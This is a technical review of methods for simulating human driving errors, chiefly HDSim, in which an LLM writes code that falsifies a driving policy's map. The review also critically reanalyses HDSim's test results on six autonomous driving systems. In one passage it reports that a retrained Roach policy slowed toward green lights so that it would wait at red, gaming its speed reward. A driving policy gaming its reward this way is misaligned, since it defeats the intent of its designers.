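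The team also simulated 215 drivers with different attentional habits and estimated each driver's habits from 80 short drives, about 12 minutes of driving in total. The estimates matched the true values well, but the team already knew the policy and the possible habits, and no human drivers took part.

A simulated driver who fails to notice a car ahead causes a rear-end collision, and one who fails to notice a car in the next lane causes a sideswipe. Because the driver has no reason to brake, the impact can be more severe than after a misjudged gap, when the driver usually slows down but too late.

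### Outdated information

A driver with reaction time T′ responds at time t to the scene at time t − T′. Treiber and colleagues delay every input, including the driver's own speed. If the policy has no memory, this is equivalent to carrying out each action T′ seconds late, so the delay could equally count as an action-level perturbation. The equivalence fails when only some inputs are delayed. Van Lint and colleagues, for example, delay information about surrounding vehicles but not the driver's own speed.

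A delay in perception does no harm as long as nothing changes. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s with 25 m between them, and both brake equally hard to a stop. The car behind ends up 20 m closer for each second its driver reacts late, so it hits the car ahead if the delay exceeds 1.25 seconds. That limit is the *time headway*, the gap divided by the speed.

Drivers who look further ahead can do better than this limit. Treiber and colleagues simulated a column of 100 cars behind a lead car that slowed from 15.3 to 14.0 m/s. When each driver watched only the next car, the disturbance died out for reaction times of up to 0.8 seconds. When drivers watched the five cars ahead, it died out for reaction times of up to 1.3 seconds, and crashes began only above 1.8 seconds, which is longer than the 1.68-second time headway. The same delay may therefore be less dangerous for a learned policy that receives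 a map with many vehicles than for a rule based on only one.

SUMO can also make information outdated without a fixed delay. Its imperfect driver extrapolates the last perceived gap and speed difference, and registers a new value only when it differs enough from the extrapolated one. With an awareness of 0.5 and a gap of 30 m, the thresholds are 1.5 m for the gap and 1.5 m/s for the speed difference. If the car ahead begins to brake at 2 m/s², this driver registers the changed speed difference only after about 0.75 seconds, assuming no other perception error, while a fully attentive driver notices at once. Users can also lengthen the time between a driver's decisions as awareness falls.

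In HMIway-env, a distracted driver repeats their last action until they regain attention. The simulator decides five times a second whether the driver's state changes. At each step, an easily distracted driver has a 0.8 chance of losing attention and a 0.2 chance of regaining it. Without warnings, this driver is distracted 80% of the time, for an average of one second at a time. A more attentive driver has these probabilities reversed and is distracted 20% of the time, for an average of a quarter of a second at a time.

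A driver who was accelerating when the distraction began keeps accelerating. Freezing the driver's entire observation would have the same effect if the policy has no memory and always responds to the same observation with the same action. But if the driver could still read the speedometer, the policy would ease off near its desired speed, whereas repeating the "speed up" action would keep the driver accelerating. DeCastro and colleagues showed 500 people examples of the simulated driving in an online survey. The answers broadly matched what people expect of distracted and cautious drivers, but the team notes that this needs checking on a wider set of examples.

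Astarita and Giofré (2019), in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, use a simpler form of distraction to produce crashes deliberately. They first simulate ordinary traffic. Then, for every vehicle and every second, they ask what would happen if the driver became a "zombie" who stops reacting and holds the current speed for one to seven seconds. The vehicle continues straight ahead or at 15 degrees to either side, and the program checks whether it would hit another vehicle, assuming that the other drivers stay on their simulated paths and do not react either.

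Astarita and Giofré add up the energy of all these potential crashes. For two vehicles of masses m₁ and m₂ that collide with a relative speed ΔV and stay together, the energy is

E = ½ · m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · ΔV²

A head-on collision between two 1,000 kg cars, each travelling at 15 m/s, releases 225,000 joules. A rear-end collision between the same cars, with the rear car at 15 m/s and the front car at 10 m/s, releases only 6,250 joules. The total therefore depends heavily on head-on collisions.

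One test case was a 200 m stretch of undivided two-way road, simulated once as a straight road and once with a bend. A standard analysis, which looks for vehicles on course to collide within 1.5 seconds, found no conflicts on either version. With zombie drivers, total crash energy was 30% higher on the road with the bend. Most of the energy on both versions came from vehicles that veered left into oncoming traffic, a result that was due as much to the imposed 15-degree angle as to the distraction. For drivers who continued straight ahead, crash energy rose from about 16,000 joules on the straight road to 378,000 joules on the road with the bend, because they did not follow the curve.

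Astarita and Giofré also compared a junction without signals, a roundabout and a junction with traffic lights. The junction with traffic lights was the safest, partly because queues at the lights kept vehicles slow, and the junction without signals was the most dangerous. This ranking held in two simulators and for distractions of three, five and seven seconds. Their comparison of two toll plazas is harder to interpret. They write that manual toll booths on the main carriageway increase the risk, in line with real crash data, but their table, as labelled, shows the higher crash energy for the other layout.

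The study evaluates roads, not driving systems. A tester using zombie drivers to test a driving system would have to let the system respond, which would presumably prevent many of the potential crashes.

### Vehicles hidden behind other vehicles

An attentive driver can still miss a car when a van blocks the view. Such an *occlusion* also deletes a vehicle from the driver's observation, but the positions of the vehicles determine which one disappears and for how long. In *I Know You Can't See Me*, Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021) study occlusion by moving traffic. They cite a US survey that attributes 7.8% of junction-related collisions to drivers turning with an obstructed view.

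Their analysis uses *hypergames*, an extension of game theory to players who disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose car 1 is about to turn left behind a van that is also turning left, while car 2 approaches from the opposite direction. The van hides the two cars from each other. For illustration, give each driver 1 point for crossing the junction, 0 for waiting and −10 for a collision. The payoffs, with car 1's first, are:

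| | Car 2 proceeds | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 turns | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Car 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both drivers can see everything, they play this game. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice. In each, one car goes and the other waits. Car 2 has right of way, so car 1 waits and nobody crashes. Kahn and colleagues call this shared game level 0.

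At level 1, each driver makes the best choice in the game they can see. The driver of car 1 can't see car 2, so in that driver's game turning earns 1 point and waiting earns 0, and car 1 follows the van. The driver of car 2 can't see car 1, so car 2 proceeds. The two cars crash, which is the one outcome in which both drivers lose 10 points. A driver at level 2 knows that others may be playing different games and can therefore predict the crash.

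Kahn and colleagues use simulation to measure the added danger, or occlusion risk. They take the smallest distance between vehicles when every driver sees everything and subtract the smallest distance when each driver plays the game only with the road users it can see. If these distances are 6 m and 0 m, the occlusion risk is 6 m.

The team applied this measure to left and right turns from recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian junction. They inserted an extra vehicle at many positions in each scene and traced lines of sight to check whether it hid one vehicle from another. They then calculated what each driver would do and kept the scenes that ended in a collision. They discarded scenes where the view cleared immediately and an emergency manoeuvre prevented the crash.

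This procedure produced 80 collisions, compared with 2 from the recorded scenes without inserted vehicles. The paper reports this as a 4000% gain, and its abstract calls it a speedup, although the comparison counts collisions, not computing time. The same calculation predicted the two baseline collisions from recorded positions; neither happened on the road. Because the baseline is so small, one more collision in it would have cut the fortyfold gain to 27-fold, and one fewer would have raised it to 80-fold.

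The gain comes entirely from examining more scenes. The recordings contained 1,534 scenes with an occlusion, and inserting vehicles produced 105,914, or 69 times as many. About one in 770 recorded occlusions led to a collision, compared with one in 1,320 with an inserted vehicle, so a typical inserted vehicle was no more dangerous than a real one. The method is still useful for testing because it supplies a greater variety of dangerous situations than the recordings do.

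Of the 80 collisions, 53 were front-to-front, 21 were angle collisions, 4 were sideswipes and 2 were front-to-rear. Sixty-nine involved a driver who had "tagged on" to a turning vehicle, as car 1 does behind the van. All but two occurred during left turns, so the mix of crash types partly reflects the manoeuvres the team selected.

The two vehicles came into each other's view an average of 1.65 seconds before impact, with a range of 0.5 to 3 seconds. Kahn and colleagues put the average human reaction time at 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, which leaves a typical driver 0.15 to 0.35 seconds to brake or swerve.

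## How HDSim turns driving styles into misperceptions

HDSim uses a large language model (LLM) to choose what a tired or aggressive driver gets wrong and to program that misperception, which a tester would otherwise have to do by hand. The tester names a driving style, and the LLM writes code that falsifies the driver's bird's-eye view (BEV).

### One core and three layers

Li and colleagues describe a driver as a core of ability surrounded by three layers of influence. The core covers skills such as stopping at a red light, avoiding an obstacle and turning at a junction. They assume that all rational, licensed drivers share these skills, so a single network can supply them for every vehicle. The layers account for the differences between drivers, and the outer ones are less stable.

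| Layer | States used in the tests | When the LLM rewrites the layer's rule | What it works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | normal, aggressive, cautious | never after the start | the style description |
| Physical state | normal, drunk, fatigued | every 2,000 simulation steps | the previous rule |
| Attention | normal, distracted | at random moments | the style description |

A style combines one state from each layer, such as (aggressive, normal, distracted). This gives 18 combinations, including the one in which every layer is normal.

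Li and colleagues distinguish physical influences that occur as episodes, such as drunkenness, from those that build up and change behaviour once they pass a threshold, such as fatigue. But their published algorithm has no variable for accumulated fatigue. It passes the old rule to the LLM and gets back an updated one, so any build-up depends on what the LLM writes.

The assumption that all drivers share the same core is doubtful for drunk drivers, because alcohol impairs coordination as well as perception. HDSim can represent poor coordination only as an error in the driver's map.

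### From a style to an edited map

Li and colleagues call their mechanism *Perception-Mediated Behavior Influence*. The LLM writes a short description of the driver, for example someone who tailgates, accelerates through sparse traffic and ignores speed limits. It then translates the description into three perceptual rules, one per layer. A rule might make vehicles ahead look further away than they are for a driver who underestimates risk, or make straight lane markings look curved for a drunk driver.

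Next, the LLM turns these rules into code. Li and colleagues supply functions that edit the BEV, for instance by changing an object's size or position or the state of a traffic light. They count 16 such functions in their August 2025 preprint, covering motion, space, traffic signals and lane layout. A generated instruction might amount to "multiply the distance to every vehicle ahead by 1.4" (the number is invented). Thresholds limit the size of the edits, but neither version of the paper gives their values.

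The LLM needs no further training for this work because its prompt contains the instructions. The prompt also includes relevant examples from a library of 62 scripts that the team wrote by hand. This library somewhat qualifies the preprint's aim of simulating driving styles without handcrafted rules. Still, a tester can request a new style in words and may not need to write another script.

HDSim uses two LLMs. GPT-4o-mini writes the descriptions and code, and Llama 3.1, running locally, helps validate them. The preprint mentions checks against the current scene and corrections during the run, but does not explain how they work.

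### Roach, the policy that receives the map

Every HDSim driver is built around Roach, short for "RL (reinforcement learning) coach". *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) introduced Roach to teach other networks to drive from camera images. Roach itself receives a bird's-eye view (BEV), which the simulator draws from the true positions of all objects, instead of camera images.

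This BEV is a stack of 15 images, each 192 pixels square. Three show the drivable area, the intended route and the lane markings. The other twelve show vehicles, pedestrians, and traffic lights and stop signs, each at four moments: now and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ago. Since each image shows only positions, Roach has to infer other vehicles' speeds from the sequence. Separately from the BEV, it receives six exact measurements of its own car, including its speed, so a driver with a false BEV still receives its correct speed.

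At five pixels per metre, the map covers a square 38.4 metres on each side. The car sits 40 pixels above the bottom edge, so the map shows Roach 30.4 metres ahead but only 8 metres behind. Even an attentive HDSim driver therefore has almost no information about traffic approaching from behind.

The short view ahead also limits how far HDSim can move a vehicle. If HDSim keeps Roach's original map, a rule that makes distances look longer will also make some vehicles invisible. With a factor of 1.4, for example, a car more than 21.7 metres ahead would land beyond the map's top edge.

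Zhang and colleagues trained Roach in six CARLA towns at once, at ten steps per simulated second. The 10 million steps correspond to about 278 hours of driving. At each step, Roach earned a reward with several parts:

- speed: 1 − |v − v_desired| / 6, with speeds in metres per second
- position: −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of its route
- direction: −1 for each radian between the car's heading and that of the route
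- steering: −0.1 if the steering changed noticeably since the previous step

A training drive ended with a penalty if Roach had a collision, ran a red light or missed a stop sign, and the penalty grew with the car's speed. The training also pushed Roach towards slowing down in situations like those in the ten seconds before such an event.

The desired speed is 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) on a clear road and falls linearly to zero as an obstacle gets closer. If HDSim draws the car ahead further away, Roach should drive faster, as an aggressive driver would. But Roach had no incentive to exceed 6 m/s, so moving objects on its map is unlikely to produce the driver who ignores speed limits. That would require a version of Roach trained to drive faster, which Li and colleagues do not mention.

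Roach averaged a Driving Score of 85 over 76 routes under its training conditions, compared with 78 for a rule-based driver that Zhang and colleagues had tuned by hand. HDSim's tests take place in one of Roach's six training towns, which should help. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach for a harder CARLA benchmark, with more dangerous scenarios and traffic at up to 80 km/h. It averaged 22 there, with a standard deviation of 14 between training runs. The shared core is therefore competent in slow city traffic but may not be on faster roads.

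Zhang, Liniger and colleagues have published Roach's code and trained network, so a tester can use Roach without having to train it. The licence covers only personal and research use, so a company would have to ask for a commercial licence.

### One time step for an aggressive driver

Suppose an aggressive driver is travelling at 6 m/s behind a car doing 4 m/s, and the true distance between them is 15 metres. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow HDSim's algorithm.

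1. HDSim gets the true positions and speeds of all nearby objects from the simulator.
2. It checks whether the rule for physical state or attention is due for rewriting. Neither is, so it does not call the LLM. The personality rule from the start of the drive still applies: vehicles ahead look further away.
3. It goes through the objects on the map and selects the editing functions that the rules require for each one. The car ahead needs a change of position, while a pedestrian on the pavement stays as it is.
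4. It calculates the size of the edit from the value at the previous step. The factor was 1.4 and remains 1.4, so the new distance is 21 metres.
5. It redraws the map. The white rectangle for the car ahead moves from 75 to 105 pixels in front of the driver.
6. Roach receives the edited map and the driver's true speed. It outputs an acceleration of −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means light braking. On the true map it would have output −0.4.
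7. The simulator applies the light braking in the true scene, where the other car is 15 metres away.

A tenth of a second later, the true distance is about 14.8 metres, but the map shows 20.7. The driver keeps approaching until Roach brakes hard enough for the distance it perceives, and by then the true distance is much shorter.

In π(f(o)), f is the LLM's code and π is Roach. The LLM never chooses a driving action, which also prevents conflicts between two decision makers.

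The editing step is less straightforward for a drunk driver. Roach's map shows the lane markings, the drivable area and the intended route in separate images. If HDSim bends only the markings, the road and the route stay straight. Roach's reward depended on its distance from the route, so it may largely ignore the curved lines. To make the car weave reliably, HDSim would probably have to bend the route too, but Li and colleagues do not say whether it does. The edits clearly affect Roach in some way, because in ordinary traffic their drunk drivers lost more points than drivers with any other single influence.

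### Timing and consistency

Li and colleagues measure the interval between updates to physical states in steps, but do not say how long a step lasts. At Roach's training rate of ten steps per second, 2,000 steps last 200 seconds. Real fatigue develops over hours, so these updates can represent fluctuations in a tired driver better than the onset of fatigue. A short route may end before any update occurs.

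Attention changes follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at a constant average rate. Li and colleagues set this rate at 0.064 but do not state the unit. If the rate is per second, attention changes every 15.6 seconds on average, and the chance of at least one change within ten seconds is about 47% (1 − e^(−0.64)). If it is per step, attention changes every 1.6 seconds on average at ten steps per second.

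The second reading is hard to reconcile with how often the LLM is reportedly called. The algorithm calls it at each attention event, which would mean about 128 calls in 2,000 steps, but Li and colleagues report only three to six per route. Even if the rate is per second, it matches that figure only for drives of about a minute or less, unless most events reuse existing code.

The algorithm also has no step that ends a lapse of attention. Each rule applies until the next random event replaces it, so a distracted driver recovers only if the LLM happens to write a rule with little or no distortion. By contrast, drivers in DeCastro and colleagues' simulator have a separate probability of regaining attention.

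Between two rewrites, HDSim has to prevent objects from jumping around on the map. It bases each edit on the previous values, changes them linearly, and checks that the result is physically plausible, for example in speed and size. Suppose the perceived distance to the car ahead should grow from 15 to 21 metres. If this happened within half a second, the car would appear to Roach to travel 12 m/s faster than it does. Over three seconds, the same change adds only 2 m/s.

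Even the gradual change distorts the apparent speed of the car ahead. The car is travelling at 4 m/s but appears to travel at 6 m/s during those three seconds, the same speed as the driver behind it. The edit is meant to falsify distance, but it also temporarily hides that the gap is closing. HDSim must also edit the three earlier moments on Roach's map consistently with the current one, or the car will still appear to jump. The paper does not describe how HDSim handles those earlier moments.

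The preprint based consistency on two ideas from psychology, which the final version omits. One is the Weber–Fechner law, under which how noticeable a change is depends on its size relative to the original stimulus, so a one-metre shift at a distance of 10 metres would be about as noticeable as a two-metre shift at 20 metres.

The other is David Lee's 1976 theory that drivers time their braking by judging how soon they would hit the car ahead. They can judge this from how quickly its image grows, without knowing the distance. This theory fits poorly with a constant distance factor, which also scales the closing speed and so leaves the time to collision unchanged. At a true distance of 15 metres and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the collision is 7.5 seconds away. On the edited map the distance is 21 metres and shrinks at 2.8 m/s, which also gives 7.5 seconds. A person who brakes as Lee describes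 would not be misled, but Roach probably would be, because its reward tied the desired speed to distance.

### The cost of a run

Calling an LLM for every driving decision would be very slow. *Sustained Heterogeneity*, a traffic study from August 2026, had an LLM choose each vehicle's speed twice a second. It reports 13,200 calls and an estimated running time of 10 to 15 hours for 22 vehicles over 300 simulated seconds. HDSim avoids this delay because its LLM writes code that runs at every step without a new call. Even if each of 30 drivers needed six calls per route, the total would be 180.

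Most of HDSim's regular cost comes from editing the maps and running Roach. Li and colleagues measured the time per simulation step on one graphics card:

| Background drivers | HDSim (seconds per step) | Rule-based traffic (seconds per step) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0229 | 0.0057 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.0341 | 0.0080 | 4.3 |
| 70 | 0.0480 | 0.0131 | 3.7 |

The team nevertheless says the overall running time, including the LLM, is comparable to that of rule-based traffic in CARLA. Both can be true if the rest of the simulation takes much longer. For example, if drawing camera images for the tested system and running that system took 0.2 seconds per step, 30 HDSim drivers would make the whole simulation only about 8% slower. Li and colleagues do not report how long an LLM call takes, but the calls for different drivers can run in parallel. HDSim also records each run, so testers can replay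 it without an LLM.

### What the edited map explains

After an accident, an inspector can read the code that changed the map. In the example above, that code turned 15 metres into 21. A network trained on recordings of aggressive drivers has no such code to read, because the aggressive behaviour is spread over all its parameters.

The inspector still has to explain why Roach responded to the edited map as it did. Roach has about 1.53 million parameters, none of which encodes a rule such as "brake when the car ahead is close". In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) regard this lack of explanations as an obstacle to using such policies in automated driving. Roach also trained only on maps drawn from true positions. *Privileged to Predicted* (2023) attributes at least part of Roach's advantage over sensor-based agents to the noisy, complex input those agents receive. Roach's good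 results with exact maps therefore do not show that it will respond sensibly to distorted ones.

Some of Roach's mistakes do not come from misperception. According to Zhang and colleagues, it tends to collide after right turns because the rule that set its desired speed during training did not cover vehicles and pedestrians on the right. It also slows down for cars in neighbouring lanes on multi-lane roads. Jaeger and colleagues found that their retrained version drove unusually slowly towards green lights, apparently so that it would reach them when they were red, because waiting at a red light earned the full speed reward.

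Suppose an aggressive HDSim driver turns right and hits the tested car. The record shows an exaggerated distance, and an inspector could easily blame it for a crash that Roach would have caused anyway. A better check would be to restart the simulation shortly before the turn, with the same positions and speeds but a true map. If the crash still happens, the misperception was not necessary for it. Otherwise, the edit made the difference, though which part of the map mattered may remain unclear. Samadi and colleagues' method could help identify that part by searching for small changes to the most influential pixels that make a policy choose a different action.

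Li and colleagues show the true and edited maps side by side in three case studies, but did not test whether seeing both maps helps inspectors find the cause of a crash more often or more quickly.

### Measured effects and the language model's guesses

The code also leaves open whether a person in the given state would misperceive the road in that way. Li and colleagues cite psychological research for each layer, but it supports the general categories better than the individual edits:

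- For personality, they cite a driving-style inventory. It can sort people into aggressive and cautious drivers, but that does not establish that aggressive drivers perceive longer distances.
- The source for physical state is a study of fatigue, alcohol and serious crashes in French national data. It connects these conditions with crashes and provides no basis for curved lane markings.
- For attention, they draw on research into limited mental resources, awareness of a changing situation, and distraction. This supports the general idea that distracted drivers miss things or notice them late, though it does not supply the rate of 0.064.
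- The groups of editing functions come with a reference to a 1996 paper on the usability of visual programming languages, which has nothing to do with how drivers perceive a road.

The Weber–Fechner law and Lee's theory come closest to measured perception. Even in the preprint, they governed only how edits change over time, not which edits a drunk or aggressive driver should receive. The LLM chooses the edits by its own judgement, guided by the team's principles and 62 examples. Treiber and colleagues' human driver model covers a much narrower range of errors, but its speed error at least has an experimental basis.

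LLMs seem to have learned something about how people drive. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), LLMs given no examples reproduced some of the ways human drivers respond to distance in a simplified merging task. The study calls their validity as models of human behaviour "conditional" and recommends tests in richer scenarios. It examined how LLMs drive, so it offers no direct evidence that they can tell how a road looks to a drunk driver.

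## What HDSim's traffic did to six driving systems

Li and colleagues ran their tests in CARLA 0.9.10, on ten routes through Town05, one of the simulator's built-in towns. Fixed routes in this town were already a common closed-loop test, according to the paper introducing *Bench2Drive*. Thirty background drivers shared the roads with the tested system. The team ran each route three times, for a total of 30 drives with each kind of traffic.

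They used version 1.0 of the CARLA scoring rules, under which each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6.

In the baseline, all thirty drivers have a normal personality, physical state and attention. They are apparently the same Roach drivers with accurate maps. Li and colleagues call this conventional testing, but conventional traffic in CARLA follows rules. They do not report how the tested systems score in that traffic.

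### InterFuser in seventeen kinds of traffic

Li and colleagues tested InterFuser most thoroughly. They chose this 2022 system, which combines data from several sensors, for its strong results in CARLA. It scored 100 in normal traffic, so it committed no infractions in any of the 30 drives. The table shows how many points it lost when all 30 drivers had the same style. Because the baseline is 100, these are also percentage losses.

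| Physical state and attention | Normal personality | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| Drunk | 52.3 | 64.7 | 14.7 |
| Fatigued | 38.1 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| Distracted | 35.4 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| Drunk and distracted | 31.3 | 57.0 | 24.1 |
| Fatigued and distracted | 60.0 | 55.3 | 46.7 |

InterFuser finished every route among aggressive drivers, so it lost points there only for infractions. The paper does not break these down by type, but if they were all collisions with vehicles, the score of 45.5 implies about 1.6 collisions per route.

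Drunk drivers lowered InterFuser's score almost as much, but they seem to have done so more by keeping it from reaching its destination than by causing collisions. InterFuser completed only 61.2% of the route on average, so at least 12 of the 30 drives ended early. The drunk drivers may have blocked the road, but the paper gives no reason for the early endings. Dividing InterFuser's score of 47.7 by 61.2 gives a rough penalty factor of 0.78, equivalent to one vehicle collision in about half of the drives.

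Some of Li and colleagues' general conclusions do not match these numbers. They write that personality has a stronger effect than physical state or attention, which is true of aggression but not of caution. On average, the two personalities lowered scores by 38.2 points, compared with 45.2 for the two physical states. In their preprint, they also wrote that distraction mainly reduces route completion, but InterFuser completed every route when distraction was the only influence. The final version omits that claim.

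The effects are also not additive. Drunk drivers lowered InterFuser's score by 52.3 points and distracted drivers by 35.4, but drivers who were both lowered it by only 31.3. If each influence had removed the same share of the score as it did alone, InterFuser would have scored 0.477 × 0.646, or 30.8 points, instead of 68.7. The same calculation for fatigue and distraction predicts 40.0 points, exactly what InterFuser scored. Of the eight pairs of influences, four lowered the score more than either influence alone, three lowered it less than either, and one fell in between.

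The preprint described aggression and drunkenness as strongly synergistic. They were the most damaging pair, but if their effects had been independent, the drop would have been 78.3 points rather than 64.7. The final version says more cautiously that influences can reinforce, neutralise or interfere with one another. For example, distraction may disrupt the consistent behaviour of a drunk driver. This explanation could be true, but it is hard to test because it allows for any outcome.

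The LLM may also have changed more than one thing at a time, since its rule for a drunk driver may differ from its rule for a driver who is drunk and distracted. Chance could also explain the result, especially with only ten routes.

Mixed traffic cost InterFuser 36.9 points, and it completed 87.3% of the average route. This traffic had ten drivers of each of three styles:

- fatigued and distracted, with a normal personality
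- aggressive and drunk
- cautious and distracted

When all thirty drivers shared one of these styles, InterFuser lost 60.0, 64.7 and 48.3 points respectively. The mixture was less damaging than any single style, even though it contained no normal drivers. Li and colleagues suggest that conflicting styles offset one another. Mixed traffic is also the closest of these conditions to a real street, where thirty drivers would not normally all be drunk, so its result deserves more weight than the larger losses.

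### Why cautious drivers also cost points

InterFuser finished every route among cautious drivers but still lost 21.9 points, even though drivers who keep a long distance and brake early should be easy to share a road with. One collision with another vehicle in slightly more than half of the drives would explain this loss.

Li and colleagues mention that cautious drivers brake heavily, sometimes for obstacles that are still far away. If a cautious driver's map shows a stationary car 10 metres ahead when it is really 20 metres ahead, the driver brakes hard before it is necessary. A tested system that is following and expects the driver to keep moving may then hit the driver's car. Such a collision would be a useful finding, because a safe system has to leave enough room for unexpected braking.

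The background drivers' own results suggest this may not be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues scored a cautious driver as if it were the tested system, it did slightly worse than a normal driver. It still finished every route, so it must have committed more infractions. Underestimating distances should not make a driver collide more often, unless it brakes in front of someone who cannot stop in time. Perhaps the edited map also caused Roach to make mistakes in some situations.

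InterFuser also had no room to improve. Its baseline score was 100, so any change in traffic could only lower the score or leave it the same. A lower score among cautious drivers therefore does not show that caution in particular is dangerous.

### Five more systems

Li and colleagues then tested five other systems in normal traffic, in the two kinds of uniform traffic they had selected as hardest for InterFuser, and in mixed traffic. TF++ (TransFuser++) and AIM learned to drive by imitation and do well in closed-loop tests. The team classes VAD and ST-P3 as open-loop models, and LMDrive uses an LLM.

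Each cell below gives the Driving Score, then the loss, both in points and as a percentage of the system's score in normal traffic. Li and colleagues report only the percentages, and the other values follow from them.

| Tested system | Normal | Aggressive | Aggressive and drunk | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 90.6 | 43.9 (−46.7; 51.6%) | 41.2 (−49.4; 54.5%) | 64.1 (−26.5; 29.2%) |
| AIM | 82.4 | 26.7 (−55.7; 67.6%) | 30.3 (−52.1; 63.2%) | 62.2 (−20.2; 24.5%) |
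| VAD | 13.9 | 10.2 (−3.7; 26.6%) | 9.3 (−4.6; 33.1%) | 10.0 (−3.9; 28.1%) |
| ST-P3 | 5.56 | 3.50 (−2.06; 37.1%) | 3.80 (−1.76; 31.7%) | 4.12 (−1.44; 25.9%) |
| LMDrive | 19.8 | 15.5 (−4.3; 21.9%) | 15.2 (−4.6; 23.3%) | 15.5 (−4.3; 21.7%) |

The results for TF++ and AIM are the best evidence that the effect is not limited to InterFuser. The team chose the two uniform styles because they had lowered InterFuser's scores, and the same styles cut the scores of these two other competent systems by between half and two thirds.

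The three competent systems, InterFuser, TF++ and AIM, scored 100, 90.6 and 82.4 in normal traffic, but almost the same in mixed traffic, at 63.1, 64.1 and 62.2. A demanding test should usually separate good systems from mediocre ones, but this one barely distinguished these three. One possible reason is that many of the collisions were unavoidable for all of them.

VAD, ST-P3 and LMDrive were more stable than the competent systems, but all three scored below 20 in normal traffic, so their scores had little room to fall. In normal traffic, VAD completed only 34.6% of the average route and LMDrive 26.4%. ST-P3 completed 72.6%, but with a penalty equivalent to about five vehicle collisions per route. Li and colleagues instead suggest that these models may take more account of interactions between vehicles, or that LMDrive benefits from its LLM.

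Percentage losses adjust for low starting scores but not for short distances, and a system that stops after a third of its route meets fewer aggressive drivers. One way to adjust for distance is to assume that aggressive traffic removes the same proportion of a system's score on every kilometre. TF++ kept 48.4% of its score over nearly the whole route, so over the first 34.6% it would have kept 0.484^0.346, or about 78%, a loss of 22%. The same calculation gives a loss of 32% for AIM. VAD's actual loss of 26.6% lies between the two.

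Given LMDrive's shorter distance, the calculation predicts a loss of 17% to 26%, and the actual loss was 21.9%. ST-P3 lost 37.1%, slightly less than the predicted 41% to 56%. The calculation is crude, but it explains most of the apparent stability without assuming any special skill at handling interactions.

VAD's results elsewhere also show how strongly a low score depends on route length. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists VAD's score as 42.4 on Bench2Drive, where routes average 150 metres, and 3.95 on Longest6 v2, where they are one to two kilometres long. VAD completed 6.44% of the distance on the longer routes.

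### The claim of 68% more failures

The abstract of the final HDSim paper states that the traffic reveals 68% more failures of the tested vehicles. Elsewhere in the paper and throughout the preprint, the figure is "up to 68%". Neither version includes a table of failure counts or explains how the team calculated the number.

The nearest published figure is AIM's 67.6% loss of Driving Score among aggressive drivers. If the claim comes from that figure, the figure measures something else. AIM finished all its routes in both conditions. If vehicle collisions were its only infractions, a score of 82.4 would mean about 0.4 collisions per route and a score of 26.7 about 2.6, which is roughly six times as many, or an increase of about 500%.

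InterFuser had no infractions in normal traffic, so a percentage increase in its infractions cannot be calculated. In the tables, aggressive traffic cut the scores of three competent systems by 52% to 68%, and mixed traffic cut them by 25% to 37%.

### How well the background drivers drive

HDSim's drivers could lower the tested systems' scores by driving badly in ways unrelated to human error. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave each of five driving styles to a single driver and scored that driver in normal traffic. All five drivers completed their routes, but each scored below the normal driver's 91.2.

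Their losses are probably in points, because the paper prints them without the percent sign it uses for its other losses. If they are percentages, the largest loss is 11.5 points rather than 12.6, which makes little difference.

Li and colleagues conclude that the check rules out insufficiently robust drivers as an explanation for the tested systems' losses. It does show that the drivers can follow a route and reach its end. However, the losses in the two experiments match closely:

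| Style | Loss of the background driver itself | InterFuser's loss among such drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk | 12.6 | 52.3 |
| Aggressive | 12.0 | 54.5 |
| Fatigued | 8.8 | 38.1 |
| Distracted | 7.0 | 35.4 |
| Cautious | 3.2 | 21.9 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, though with only five styles this figure is imprecise. The worse the background drivers drove, the more points InterFuser lost, which is the opposite of what the team's conclusion suggests. How badly those drivers drove may therefore matter much more than what they misperceived.

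The results still have some value, because HDSim is meant to produce drivers who make mistakes. But a drop in Driving Score does not show whether those mistakes come from plausible misperceptions or from Roach's difficulty with unfamiliar maps.

Srewa and colleagues' PersonaDrive agents imitate people who drove in a simulator under instructions to be conservative, neutral or aggressive. The aggressive agent scored 88.69 on Bench2Drive and the conservative one 89.62, so aggressive driving need not produce many more infractions. However, the participants were told not to crash, and Bench2Drive's short routes leave less time for infractions to accumulate, so HDSim's aggressive driver might also have lost fewer points there.

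The check also covers only one misperceiving driver at a time. The main tests had thirty, and two of them may collide with each other and block a junction before the tested car arrives. That could explain why InterFuser failed to finish so many routes among drunk drivers, even though a single drunk driver always finished in normal traffic.

### The missing controls

Several further tests would show whether HDSim's particular misperceptions matter:

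- Random errors on the map. A tester could move vehicles by random amounts of the same average size. If InterFuser lost just as much, the layers of personality, physical state and attention would add nothing to the test's power to expose weaknesses.
- Altered actions of equal strength. A tester could give the drivers accurate maps and weaken their braking until their own score also fell by 12 points. This would compare perception-level with action-level perturbation directly.
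- Other aggressive traffic. CARLA can make its rule-following cars aggressive, and the learned simulator ProSim accepts written instructions about behaviour. Li and colleagues used both when they compared driving styles, but did not test any driving system among them.
- New code for the same style. The LLM could write each set of rules several times, to show how much the results depend on one version.

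The results show that traffic with falsified perception is harder for the driving systems than traffic without it. Without the second test in particular, they do not show that falsifying simulated road users' perception finds more weaknesses than changing their actions does.

The paper also gives no uncertainty intervals. As a rough guide, if half of the drives in a condition scored 100 and the other half 60, the standard deviation would be 20 points, and a 95% interval for the average of 30 independent drives would be about ±7 points. Three repetitions of the same route are hardly independent, however. If they always had the same outcome, the test would have only ten independent results, and the interval would widen to about ±12 points.

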